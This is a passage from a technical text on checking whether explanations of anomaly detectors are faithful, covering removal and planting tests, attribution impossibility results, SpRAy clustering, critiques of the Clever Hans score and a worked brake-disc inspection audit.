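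Two problems make even this ranking tentative. The reported p-values do not fit the correlations. SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.75 on valves has a p-value of 0.54, while its correlation of 0.09 on band saws has a p-value that rounds to zero. The paper also describes the procedure inconsistently, in one place retraining the detector after removing each band and in another comparing the outputs of a single detector. Retraining would partly measure whether the other bands contain the same information, rather than what the original detector used.

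To find Clever Hans effects, the test should compare an explanation with changes in the detector's score, not changes in its accuracy. Buck and colleagues also expect a reliable explanation to give little weight to bands whose removal improves detection, which is the wrong standard for this purpose. Removing the highest band raised the average AUROC on half of the machine types from 73.5% to 76.8%, perhaps because it contained distracting noise. If that noise changes the score, a faithful explanation has to highlight it.

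### When removal creates a new anomaly

Removal tests are especially awkward for anomaly detectors because the replacement can be unusual too. A black square pasted over a crack may raise the score more than the crack did. A recording with one frequency band set to zero may also be unlike anything a real machine produces.

The small D2Neighbors example used earlier shows how misleading this can be. The normal examples were (0, 0) and (3, 3), and the input (3, 1) had a score of 5.29, of which LRP assigned 96% to feature 2. The result of replacing one feature depends on which normal example supplies the new value:

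| Value taken from | Score after replacing feature 1 | Score after replacing feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 5.29 | 1.39 |
| (0, 0) | 2.38 | 9.00 |

If the replacement values come from the normal example (3, 3), the attribution passes the test easily. If they come from the other normal example, (0, 0), replacing the supposedly important feature raises the anomaly score, because the new point (3, 0) is not close to either example. Its values are normal individually but not in combination. Replacing features with their averages or medians can also produce abnormal combinations.

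Taking replacements from the most similar normal example reduces the problem, as the first row shows. Elrashid and colleagues instead replace the highlighted part of a recording with the autoencoder's own reconstruction of it. If the reconstruction error is $E_1$ before the replacement and $E_2$ after it, the faithfulness score is

$$\max\left(1 - \frac{E_2}{E_1},\ 0\right)$$

An error that falls from 10 to 4 gives a score of 0.6. For all six explanation methods, explanations of the masked autoencoder scored higher than those of the standard one. The masked autoencoder was slightly worse at detecting faults, with an average AUROC of 0.864 over five training runs, compared with 0.885 for the standard one, but the runs varied by more than this difference.

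The masked autoencoder's error map performed best, but this test probably favours error maps, because the replacement removes the differences they mark. The test can also make a faulty region wrongly appear unimportant, because the replacement leaves the fault in place if the autoencoder reconstructs it well. One version of the test replaced only segments that overlapped with the human annotations, so it partly measured agreement with people, which a faithfulness test is supposed to avoid.

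The brake disc factory has a better option for some of its known failure cases because its engineers crack those discs on a test rig and can photograph each one before and after. The earlier photograph supplies a realistic replacement for the cracked region, as long as the lighting and position stay the same. A team should also test its chosen type of replacement on normal images. If the patch raises the scores of sound discs, the patch is itself an anomaly and the removal test is invalid.

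### Planting an anomaly with a known cause

A team can also start from a normal input, change a few features and check whether the explanation ranks them first. Since nothing else has changed, those features must have caused any rise in the score. If the score barely rises, the detector has missed the planted anomaly, and the test can't show whether the explanation is right. The team should plant nuisance factors, such as sensor noise, as well as faults. If the noise raises the score, the explanation has to attribute the rise to it.

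*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) used both planting and removal to test explanations of detectors for tabular data. The paper introduces WAND, a detector that projects the data onto many random directions and scores how far each point sticks out. The directions in which a point sticks out, called its "witnesses", also serve as its explanation. The comparison included ECOD, which checks each feature separately for extreme values.

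The planted anomalies had 50 to 200 features, with three or six of them altered. In some, each altered feature was shifted separately. In others, the altered features looked almost normal individually but broke their usual correlation. For these tests, the table gives the probability that an altered feature ranks above an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column comes from removing and restoring features in 33 real datasets, where 1 is the best possible result and a random ranking scored about 0:

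| Explanation | Planted: separate shifts | Planted: broken correlations | Removal and restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, from its slopes | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| WAND, from its witnesses | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 |
| ECOD's own | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.290 |
| SHAP applied to WAND | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 |
| LIME applied to WAND | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 |
| Isolation Forest's own | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.031 |

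Isolation Forest's own attribution did no better than chance on the planted anomalies and barely better on real data. So an explanation taken directly from a detector's internal structure can still be nearly useless. However, Diop tested only the simplest version, which gives a feature more credit the earlier a tree cuts on it. Early cuts are as random as later ones, so this credit may mostly reflect chance. Diop did not test DIFFI, and ExIFFI did far better than random on the payment data, so the result does not apply to every explanation of an Isolation Forest.

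ECOD's explanation was almost perfect for separate shifts but much weaker on real data, so easy planted anomalies can make a method look better than it is. No method exceeded 0.68 when the anomaly was a broken correlation, such as two temperature sensors on one pipe that stop agreeing. WAND's lead warrants some caution because its inventor ran the comparison and used only the median as a replacement.

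### Attributions on attacks with known targets

Attacks on industrial plants provide a more realistic version of the planting test. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) studied industrial control systems (ICS), which run a plant using sensors and actuators such as pumps and valves. They used 156 manipulations of a sensor or actuator, 67 in two real water systems and 89 in a simulated chemical plant. The detectors predicted the plant's next readings and raised an alarm if the total error was too large.

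An earlier study had located eight out of ten attacks from the few components with the largest errors. On the larger set, the component with the largest error was the manipulated one in at most 39% of detected attacks. For the three neural networks, the manipulated component was missing even from the top ten in more than a quarter of attacks.

SHAP, the network's slopes, and LEMNA (a method similar to LIME) did better than this simple error ranking on an artificial benchmark but worse on the attacks. For one of the networks, the manipulated component was on average 19% of the way down the error ranking and 22–26% of the way down the other three methods' rankings.

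The timing of the alarm explains much of the failure. One attack on a water plant falsified a chemical sensor's value, and the alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after many other readings had drifted in response. When an alarm came very early, the data given to the explanation method was still mostly normal. When Fung and colleagues used data starting exactly when the attack did, LEMNA's average position for that network improved from 25% to 11%, but an operator would not know when an attack began.

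Even with this ideal timing, SHAP, LEMNA and the slopes ranked manipulated on/off actuators much lower than manipulated adjustable ones, placing them 25–33% of the way down their lists compared with 3–6%. A weighted average of the error ranking, the slopes and LEMNA worked better than any of the three alone.

An attribution can fail this test and still be faithful. If a detector raised the alarm because of readings that drifted after the attack, a faithful attribution should rank those readings highly. That ranking would not help an operator who needs the original cause, but an assessor checking the basis for the detector's decision would want it. Before choosing a test, a team should decide whether it needs to find the original cause or check what the detector responded to.

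Operators may accept imperfect lists if the errors are rare. Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners to rate the usefulness of hypothetical five-component lists from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.1 if the list left out the manipulated component in 10% of attacks, and 1.6 if it left it out in 50%.

### Randomising the model and comparing methods

Another check replaces the detector's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working backwards, and recomputes the heatmap at each stage. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the detector learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They found that guided backpropagation, a method known for sharp and convincing heatmaps, produced much the same heatmaps after they randomised the network's higher layers.

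D2Neighbors and KDE have no layers of learned weights, but a team can swap their stored examples for photographs of a different product. This check can only rule out an explanation method, because a heatmap that changes completely may have been wrong both before and after the swap.

Comparing several explanation methods is also useful, mainly because it shows where they disagree. If LRP highlights the rim of a disc and SHAP highlights the centre, the team can replace each region in turn and see which change lowers the score. Agreement is weaker evidence because methods can share a flaw. In the regression case that Idé and Abe analysed, for example, the explanations from both LIME and SHAP did not depend on the measured value.

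### What an attribution cannot predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods cannot reliably predict how a model will respond to a change in its input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on the background data.
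- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's share depends only on its own function.

To see the difficulty, suppose a detector scores only temperature. It gives the background reading of 0 degrees a score of 0 and the flagged reading of 10 degrees a score of 50, so completeness requires temperature's share to be 50. Raising the temperature to 11 degrees could raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the shape of the score curve near 10, but the share for the 10-degree reading is 50 in all three cases. Similarly, if a reading has the same score as the background, temperature's share is zero, even if a small change in temperature would raise the score steeply.

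Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model responds to changes in a feature. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a model that does respond, and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising one that does not. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

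The proof assumes that the background data include values outside the range of changes being considered, as they usually do. It also assumes a type of model, such as an ordinary neural network, that is flexible enough to behave in any specified way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. The result does not apply to linear models, and for very small changes the model's slope gives the right answer.

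The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at finding which features the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods such as slopes and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

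The theorem does not directly cover the LRP rules for distance-based detectors, because their shares add up to the score itself and the score function of a detector such as D2Neighbors cannot take an arbitrary shape. But the same misreading is still possible. In the D2Neighbors example, feature 2 has a large share, yet increasing it would lower the score.

A better reply is that an attribution can correctly describe how the input differs from the background. In the temperature example, 50 is exactly how much the score would fall if the reading returned to the background value. A removal test can check that figure, but the figure does not predict how the score would change if the temperature changed slightly.

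For such predictions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model many times. In their experiments, they found the true answer by making 20 copies of an input and varying one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction. The brake disc factory could do the same with lamp brightness, scoring 20 copies of each photograph between 10% darker and 10% brighter. This would show directly, without attribution, whether the detector ignores brightness within the required limits.

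### Cues that nobody suspects

Direct queries work only for factors that someone has thought of. Much of the appeal of explanations is that they might reveal the others, but there is evidence that they are bad at this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on planted, irrelevant cues and tested whether explanations would expose a cue to a user who did not know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

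These were classifiers, so the failure rate for anomaly detectors may differ. Breaking the score down by frequency can expose some cues that a pixel map hides, but someone has to think to do it. Explanations have revealed Clever Hans effects in anomaly detectors, such as the one whose score for a stained board came mostly from the wood grain. Published successes like this show that explanations can reveal these effects, but not how often they miss them.

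Attributions are therefore still useful for raising suspicions that a detector is responding to the wrong features, which the team can then test by changing the input. They cannot rule this out, because even a hundred heatmaps with nothing suspicious in them are weak evidence that the detector is sound, particularly if heatmaps display the likely nuisance factors badly.

### A minimum acceptance test

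Before testing an explanation method, the team should write down the detector's version, the method's settings, how it will replace features and what result counts as a pass. It can then run these checks:

1. Plant every type of fault and nuisance factor on the team's lists in several normal inputs. Wherever the score clearly rises, the altered features should rank near the top.
2. Take at least 50 alarms and compare replacing the highlighted region with replacing a random region of the same size and shape. A useless method would win about half of these comparisons, and would win 33 or more out of 50 less than 2% of the time. That is a low bar, since a method with 33 wins still loses to a random region in a third of alarms, so safety-critical uses need a much higher one.
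3. Make the same replacements in normal inputs. If their scores rise noticeably, choose another kind of replacement and repeat the comparison.
4. Randomise the detector, or swap its stored examples, and reject the method if its explanations hardly change.
5. Run a simple alternative, such as occlusion or an error map, through the same checks. If it does as well, there is little reason to use the more complicated method.
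6. Hide a cue. One engineer trains a copy of the detector that depends on a nuisance factor, for instance by using only photographs taken under one lamp, and confirms the dependence with direct queries. Colleagues who do not know the factor then examine explanations from both detectors and report anything suspicious.

As with the miss rate, the team should report the results separately for each type of fault and operating condition. If a method does no better than random regions, or its explanations barely change under randomisation, those explanations should not count as evidence of what the detector responds to. If a method fails only the hidden-cue trial, the team can still use it to investigate factors they already suspect.

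## Looking for wrong reasons across a whole test set

A heatmap explains one anomaly score, but an irrelevant cue may influence only some of a detector's alarms. If a supplier's stamp causes 2% of them, an engineer who looks at heatmaps for 50 randomly chosen alarms has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve the stamp. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) similarly notes that some explanations of classifiers look valid only because those images happen not to contain the irrelevant feature. A team should therefore compute attributions for the whole test set, using a method that has passed its faithfulness tests, and look for patterns.

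### Running the audit

For the brake disc detector, the audit could go as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every flagged image, with the same method, settings and colour scale throughout. Do the same for the cracked discs that the detector missed and for a sample of sound discs.
2. Where someone has marked the defect, measure how much of the score comes from inside the mark.
3. Group similar attributions and look at typical members of each group next to the original photographs.
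4. Compare each group with the lists of what the detector must respond to and must ignore. Record how many alarms the group contains and which cameras, dates and suppliers they come from.

The sound discs are needed because an attribution divides up the whole score, including the part that every image has. In the earlier invented example, the detector's scores came mostly from sensor noise. The noise was equally strong in images of sound and faulty parts, so only the scratch separated them, although a new camera still made the threshold useless. If the noise had been stronger in photographs of faulty parts, the detector could have found them without responding to scratches at all.

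To tell these situations apart, the team can copy each defect mark onto a photograph of a sound disc and add up the relevance outside the mark in both images. If the cracked discs have clearly higher totals, something besides the marked crack is helping to separate them. (Marks that are drawn too tightly would have the same effect.)

Some faults are hard to mark. For a missing bolt hole, the team can mark where the hole should be. But Ruff and colleagues ask what a good explanation of an all-black image would look like for a detector trained on handwritten digits, and there is no obvious answer. It is better to report such cases separately than to include them in an average.

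### Grouping similar heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups automatically. It first shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. It then calculates how similar each pair is, for example with

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

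where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two heatmaps and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance. A common variant sets the similarity to zero unless one heatmap is among the other's nearest neighbours. The next step computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of $S$. The number of small eigenvalues before the first large jump suggests how many groups there are. Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. The matching eigenvectors give each heatmap a few coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to assign it to a group.

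Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier for everyday photographs and found four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar scenery. The other two relied on a photographer's source tag, one in upright images and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag, and nobody had noticed. SpRAy also showed that a second classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the image borders. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 categories by hand.

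SpRAy needs some adaptation for anomaly detectors. Cracks can appear almost anywhere on a disc, so their heatmaps tend to differ, whereas a stamp or a padded border is always in the same place. A tight group of heatmaps from discs with unrelated defects is therefore suspicious. Shrinking the heatmaps can erase the traces of fine noise, so the team should repeat the grouping with each image's relevance broken down by frequency instead of by pixel.

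The analyst also has to choose how many groups to form, what to cluster, and which network layers to take relevance from. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger datasets, calls the number of groups a critical decision. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) clusters the brain scans as well as their heatmaps, then averages the heatmaps in each group. Delzer and Bender suggest using relevance from deeper layers, which can separate cues that overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a colour cast.

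They also found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with groups of very different sizes. This is a serious limitation for an audit, because a cue that causes only a few alarms forms a very small group. Even if SpRAy finds nothing suspicious, the detector may still base its decisions on the wrong cues.

### The 2020 audit of three detectors

In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues published what they believed to be the first study of the Clever Hans effect in anomaly detection. They compared KDE, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector, using LRP to explain all three. The deep detector was not purely unsupervised, because it used features from a network trained on another task and the researchers tuned one of its settings with some labelled anomalies.

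They used two datasets in which the location of each anomaly is known. For MNIST-C, the set of corrupted digits mentioned earlier, comparing each digit with its clean version shows which pixels changed. MVTec AD, the set of industrial images, comes with every defect marked by hand.

The researchers defined explanation accuracy as the cosine similarity between the heatmap $h$ and the mark $m$, after setting any negative relevance to zero:

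$$\frac{\sum_i h_i m_i}{\|h\|\,\|m\|}$$

This is 1 if the heatmap matches the mark exactly and 0 if the two do not overlap. They then defined

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection accuracy} - \text{explanation accuracy}$$

where detection accuracy is the AUROC and both are percentages. A high score is meant to identify detectors that find anomalies by using the wrong pixels.

The deep detector's result for toothbrushes is the most extreme. Its AUROC was 96.4 and its Clever Hans score was 76.0, so its explanation accuracy was 96.4 − 76.0 = 20.4. Its heatmaps overlapped very little with the marked defects, which someone who saw only the nearly perfect AUROC would not know.

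The paper lists the three highest scores for each detector. These are the ones for MVTec AD, with the explanation accuracy worked out by subtraction:

| Detector | Category | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| KDE | Grid | 71.7 | 61.4 | 10.3 |
| KDE | Zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
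| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Autoencoder | Wood | 88.5 | 64.8 | 23.7 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |

The highest scores on the digits were lower, from 31.0 to 59.7.

Individual heatmaps show what the detectors responded to instead. When a dotted line crossed a digit, KDE highlighted the whole digit as well as the line. When a digit was reduced to its outline, its interior changed from white to black, but the autoencoder highlighted only the outline. For an open zipper, the deep detector responded mostly to the border between the fabric and the white background.

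The stripe corruption gives the cleanest comparison, because all three detectors had an AUROC of 100. A developer comparing AUROCs would have had no reason to prefer any of them. But the deep detector's Clever Hans score was 59.7, so its explanation accuracy was only 40.3. Stripes did not have one of the three highest Clever Hans scores for either of the other detectors, so explanation accuracy on stripes must have been at least 69.0 for KDE and 61.4 for the autoencoder.

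### Problems with the Clever Hans score

The Clever Hans score subtracts cosine similarity from AUROC, although the two have little in common. AUROC is a probability, and random guessing gives 50. Cosine similarity measures overlap, and its minimum is 0. A detector that guesses at random and has a completely wrong heatmap therefore scores 50, higher than any of KDE's scores on the digits. One of KDE's three highest digit scores, 31.0, was for images with spatters, where its AUROC was 44.5. That AUROC is worse than chance, so KDE was wrong on these images rather than right for the wrong reasons.

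A better detector can also get a worse Clever Hans score. If its AUROC rises from 80 to 95 and its heatmaps stay the same, its Clever Hans score rises by 15. This affects the paper's ranking of detectors. The researchers put the three detectors' anomaly scores on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked this combination first on AUROC and the Clever Hans score together. The deep detector alone had a higher AUROC, so part of the combination's advantage on the Clever Hans score comes from detecting anomalies less accurately.

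The explanation accuracy is hard to interpret even without the subtraction. Suppose a defect covers 4% of an image. If a detector responds to everything, so that its heatmap has the same value at every pixel, the cosine similarity is $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 20%. It is also 20% for a detector that responds only to the defect but whose heatmap highlights just 4% of the defect's area, such as part of its edge. The toothbrush detector gets about the same figure. The share of relevance inside the mark clearly distinguishes the two cases, at 4% for the first and 100% for the second.

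Finally, a low explanation accuracy may come from the explanation method rather than the detector. Ruff and colleagues point out that there may be several ways to rewrite a detector as an equivalent neural network, and that the LRP heatmap depends on which one the researcher chooses. The same detector could therefore get two different Clever Hans scores. Regardless of the heatmap, a removal test on the marked region can show whether the detector depends on the defect.

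A team can still use the score to decide which categories to inspect first. For its records, it should report the AUROC, the miss rate at the threshold and the share of relevance inside the marks as separate figures for each type of defect.

### Why each kind of detector goes wrong

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these effects come mostly from how the detectors work and would persist with far more training data. Their argument is most precise for KDE, which, as explained earlier, in effect compares each image with the average training image. The derivation takes the average squared distance $\bar d$ out of the sum in the KDE score (up to a scale factor and a constant):

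$$s(x) = \bar d - \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma (d_j - \bar d)} \approx \bar d - \frac{\log n}{\gamma}$$

The approximation holds when every $\gamma(d_j - \bar d)$ is small. The average distance itself splits into two parts:

$$\bar d = \|x - \bar x\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|x_j - \bar x\|^2$$

where $\bar x$ is the average training image. The second part depends only on the training data, so the score varies between images only through $\|x - \bar x\|^2$. This is why KDE highlighted whole digits.

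The approximation is accurate when the products $\gamma(d_j - \bar d)$ are small. Kauffmann and colleagues justify it by noting that distances become more alike in high dimensions, but they become alike relative to their average, so the products can still be large. Suppose the distances average 20,000 and typically deviate by 300, or 1.5%. With $\gamma = 1/20{,}000$, the products are about 0.015 and the approximation is good. With $\gamma = 1/200$, they are about 1.5, and the nearest examples count much more than the rest. A team can calculate these products for its own detector to see whether the approximation applies.

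For autoencoders, the cause is the weakness described earlier: the reconstruction of an unusual image may resemble no normal image at all.

The deep one-class detector's learned features shrink some differences between inputs and enlarge others. This helps a classifier, which should ignore many differences, but an anomaly could appear in any of them. Suppose the features are $x_1$ and $0.1x_2$, and normal inputs lie at zero. A fault that changes $x_2$ by 3 and also happens to change $x_1$ by 1 scores $1 + 0.09 = 1.09$, with 92% coming from $x_1$. A fault that changes only $x_2$ by 3 scores 0.09, and the detector will probably miss it.

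The evidence for the autoencoder and the deep detector is weaker than for KDE. The paper gives a plausible mechanism and example heatmaps for each, but no experiment that changes the training data while keeping the detector the same. The researchers note that the highest scores fall in different categories for different detectors, as would be expected if the detectors' structure were responsible, but wood and grid are on the lists for both KDE and the autoencoder.

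Ruff and colleagues, who include all four researchers from the 2020 study, add a second explanation. They attribute KDE's AUROC of 94.7 on wood to a chance correlation in the test set between the grain and the defects. This is compatible with the first explanation. KDE's structure makes it respond to grain, but grain also raises the scores of sound boards, so it can help separate defective boards from sound ones only if the grain differs between them. Comparing the relevance outside the marks, as described above, would show whether the grain differs in this way.

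### When the training data is to blame

In classifiers, the usual cause is a coincidence in the training data, such as the source tag on the horse photographs. Delzer and Bender deliberately created one by adding a watermark to photographs of faces and making it bolder on most of the smiling ones. Their classifier learned to use the watermark and sometimes ignored the mouth completely.

An anomaly detector can learn the same kind of shortcut if its training includes labelled anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues showed this with FCDD, the detector whose output is a heatmap. They used the horse photographs as anomalies and ImageNet as the normal data, so the heatmaps should have highlighted horses. In some photographs, they highlighted the tag in the lower left corner and almost nothing else. They also highlighted bars, grids and fences, because many of the horses were jumping or standing in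 enclosures. Training had rewarded any feature that distinguished these photographs from ImageNet, including features unrelated to horses.

They gave example heatmaps as evidence but did not report how many detections depended on the tag. The same group later used counterfactual images to show that a detector had learned the colour of its example anomalies. Kauffmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that a detector trained without labelled anomalies can also rely on an irrelevant feature, in this case high-frequency image noise.

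The right fix depends on the cause. Liznerski and colleagues suggest cleaning or extending the training data, which makes sense if the cause is a tag or a fence. But changing the data would not stop KDE from comparing every board with the average board.

### Foreign images that look more normal than normal ones

A generative model learns the probability density $p(x)$ of its training data, so $-\log p(x)$ is a natural anomaly score. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this score can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that can compute the density exactly, on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), then tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They repeated the test with a model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and given handwritten digits (MNIST).

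The table shows the average score in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image. As with any anomaly score, higher means more unusual:

| Training data | Held-out images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (digits) |

Both models scored the foreign images as more normal than new images of the kind they were trained on. The difference is about 3,300 bits per image for the house numbers. Two other types of generative model gave similar results, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. A model trained on house numbers did not score CIFAR-10 images as more normal than house numbers. The model trained on CIFAR-10 scored images of a single colour as the most normal of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

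Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that the two have roughly the same average image but SVHN varies less around it. The KDE approximation illustrates this. If two sets of images have the same average, each set's expected squared distance from it equals that set's total variance. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the total variance is 189.2 for CIFAR-10 and 155.9 for SVHN. So a detector that measures distance from the average CIFAR-10 image would, on average, score SVHN's house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10's photographs.

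For a restricted version of Glow, the researchers derive a similar formula. If $v_c$ and $v'_c$ are the variances of the training and foreign images in colour channel $c$, the average log-likelihood of the foreign images exceeds that of the training images by approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_c \alpha_c^2\,(v_c - v'_c)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a fixed variance in the model and the $\alpha_c$ depend on its learned weights. For the house numbers, the differences in variance are 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5. All are positive and $\alpha_c^2$ is never negative, so the formula predicts the failure almost regardless of what the model learns. To check this further, the researchers moved images' pixel values towards middle grey, which reduces their variance, and the likelihood rose.

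However, the formula applies only to the restricted version of Glow, assumes equal averages, and uses an approximation that the researchers call crude. For the other models, they suggest more generally that the likelihood reflects low-level pixel statistics rather than what the image shows.

Two other groups got better results at about the same time, one by training on examples of outliers and the other by combining an ensemble with a different score. Researchers have since proposed other replacements for the plain likelihood, including likelihood regret and a score that accounts for the complexity of the input. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) cites both, and also reports that a distribution mismatch makes SVHN misleading for evaluating generative models. But that mismatch cannot explain the whole failure, because the test with clothing and digits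 used no SVHN images.

The output was wrong, so this was not a Clever Hans effect, but it still matters for the audit. A detector that gives foreign images especially low anomaly scores does not flag them, so an audit of flagged images alone would miss the problem. The team should also examine the images with the lowest scores. It can submit a blank grey image and some badly out-of-focus photographs of discs. If these score lower than sharp photographs of sound discs, the detector is treating a lack of detail as normal and may miss a crack in a blurred image. KDE's AUROC of 8% on blurred digits is a failure of this kind.

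### Auditing without defect marks

Most factories have no defect marks, but the team can often make some. An inspector can outline the cracks in a random sample of photographs, preferably before seeing any heatmaps, so that the heatmaps don't influence the outlines. For discs cracked on the test rig, the team can get a rough mark by subtracting the photograph taken before the crack from the one taken after, if the lighting and position stayed the same. Simulated cracks come with exact marks, but a detector may respond to them differently from real ones.

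Other parts of the audit need no marks. In a 2024 study, Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the contribution of each frequency over all the anomalous test images. The factory could compare this average for cracked and sound discs. If fine noise accounts for much of the score in both, the threshold depends on the camera. If it contributes more for the cracked discs, the team should find out whether someone photographed them with different equipment.

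SpRAy needs no marks either, but someone has to judge whether each group of heatmaps makes sense. The earlier evidence on hidden cues suggests that people often fail to recognise an irrelevant cue. Production records can help by showing, for example, that 90% of the heatmaps in a group come from one camera that took only 20% of the test photographs. Such a group is worth investigating even if its heatmaps look reasonable. Two engineers can also describe the groups independently, and the team can follow up where their descriptions differ.

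If the factory has no cracked discs, the team can still audit the false alarms and the highest-scoring sound discs. This shows which kinds of ordinary variation raise the score most. It gives no evidence that the detector responds to cracks, so the team has to plant some to test that.

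## Confirming a suspected wrong reason and repairing the detector

An attribution can only suggest that a detector responds to the wrong thing. To test the suspicion, a team changes the suspected factor, keeps everything else the same, and counts how many faults the detector now misses at its existing threshold.

### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose attributions suggest that fine image noise contributes much of the brake disc detector's score. The team could test this as follows:

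1. Take the original photographs of cracked and sound discs, and fix the detector version and threshold.
2. Make one copy of each photograph with less noise and one with more. An inspector checks that every crack is still visible.
3. Score all the versions and count the discs whose verdict changes.
4. Repeat the test with a factor that nobody suspects, such as a slight change of colour, for comparison.

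It is important to test a detector with both more and less noise. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, notes that more noise can make a detector malfunction, but less noise can make it accept every input as normal.

Because each disc appears in every version, the team can compare verdicts disc by disc. Suppose 12 cracked discs lose their alarm when the noise falls and one gains an alarm. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 13 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly only about once in 300 tries.

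As in a removal test, the change must not create an anomaly of its own. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tests detectors on images that are up to 60% darker or up to 15% smaller. The researchers shrink the images because enlarging them could push parts out of view, which would be a real fault. They give each test image one of seven conditions at random and compute a single AUROC over the mixture, since a deployed detector usually applies one threshold to all images.

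Computing the AUROC on a mixture of conditions reveals score shifts between them that don't show up in the AUROC for each condition. In the earlier camera example, sound parts scored 10 and scratched parts 13 with the old camera, while sound parts scored 5 and scratched parts 8 with the new one. The AUROC is 100% for each camera but 75% for an even mixture of the two, because scratched parts from the new camera score below sound parts from the old one.

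Changing several things at once can show that at least one of them matters, but not which one. In *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025), four preprocessing choices together raised the average detection score from 91.22 to 96.34, but one of them, the method of resizing the network's feature maps, made almost no difference by itself.

It is also important to compare one detector's performance across conditions. A drop from one condition to another is better evidence that the detector relies on brittle visual patterns than a gap between two detectors, which could have other causes. *VID-AD* (Nakata, 2026) presents a dataset that varies the capture conditions while keeping the arrangement of the objects the same. A method that first turns images into text beat the next best detector by 0.132 to 0.207 AUROC in all five conditions, and Nakata concludes from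 this gap that the other detectors rely on brittle visual patterns.

### The resizing experiment

Kauffmann and colleagues ran such a test in the study published as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. (The figures here come from the preprint.) They used D2Neighbors, the detector that measures distances to stored normal images, on five categories of MVTec AD.

The pixel heatmaps looked mostly reasonable, with much of the relevance on the real defects. The exception was the high-frequency response to the background mentioned earlier. The defects showed up mostly at middle frequencies. At high frequencies, the detector responded to details such as the printing on capsules, specks on pills and individual toothbrush bristles.

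The researchers then changed the method for shrinking the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps only one pixel from each small block, so the noise stays at full strength. The new method includes antialiasing, which smooths the noise away by blending neighbouring pixels. An engineer might well make this change as a routine improvement.

The average F1 score of D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and its miss rate rose from 4% to 26%. Better images made the detector worse because noise had been contributing to every score. If a new image has noise variance $\sigma^2$ at each pixel and a stored image has $\sigma_j^2$, and the noise is independent, it adds on average

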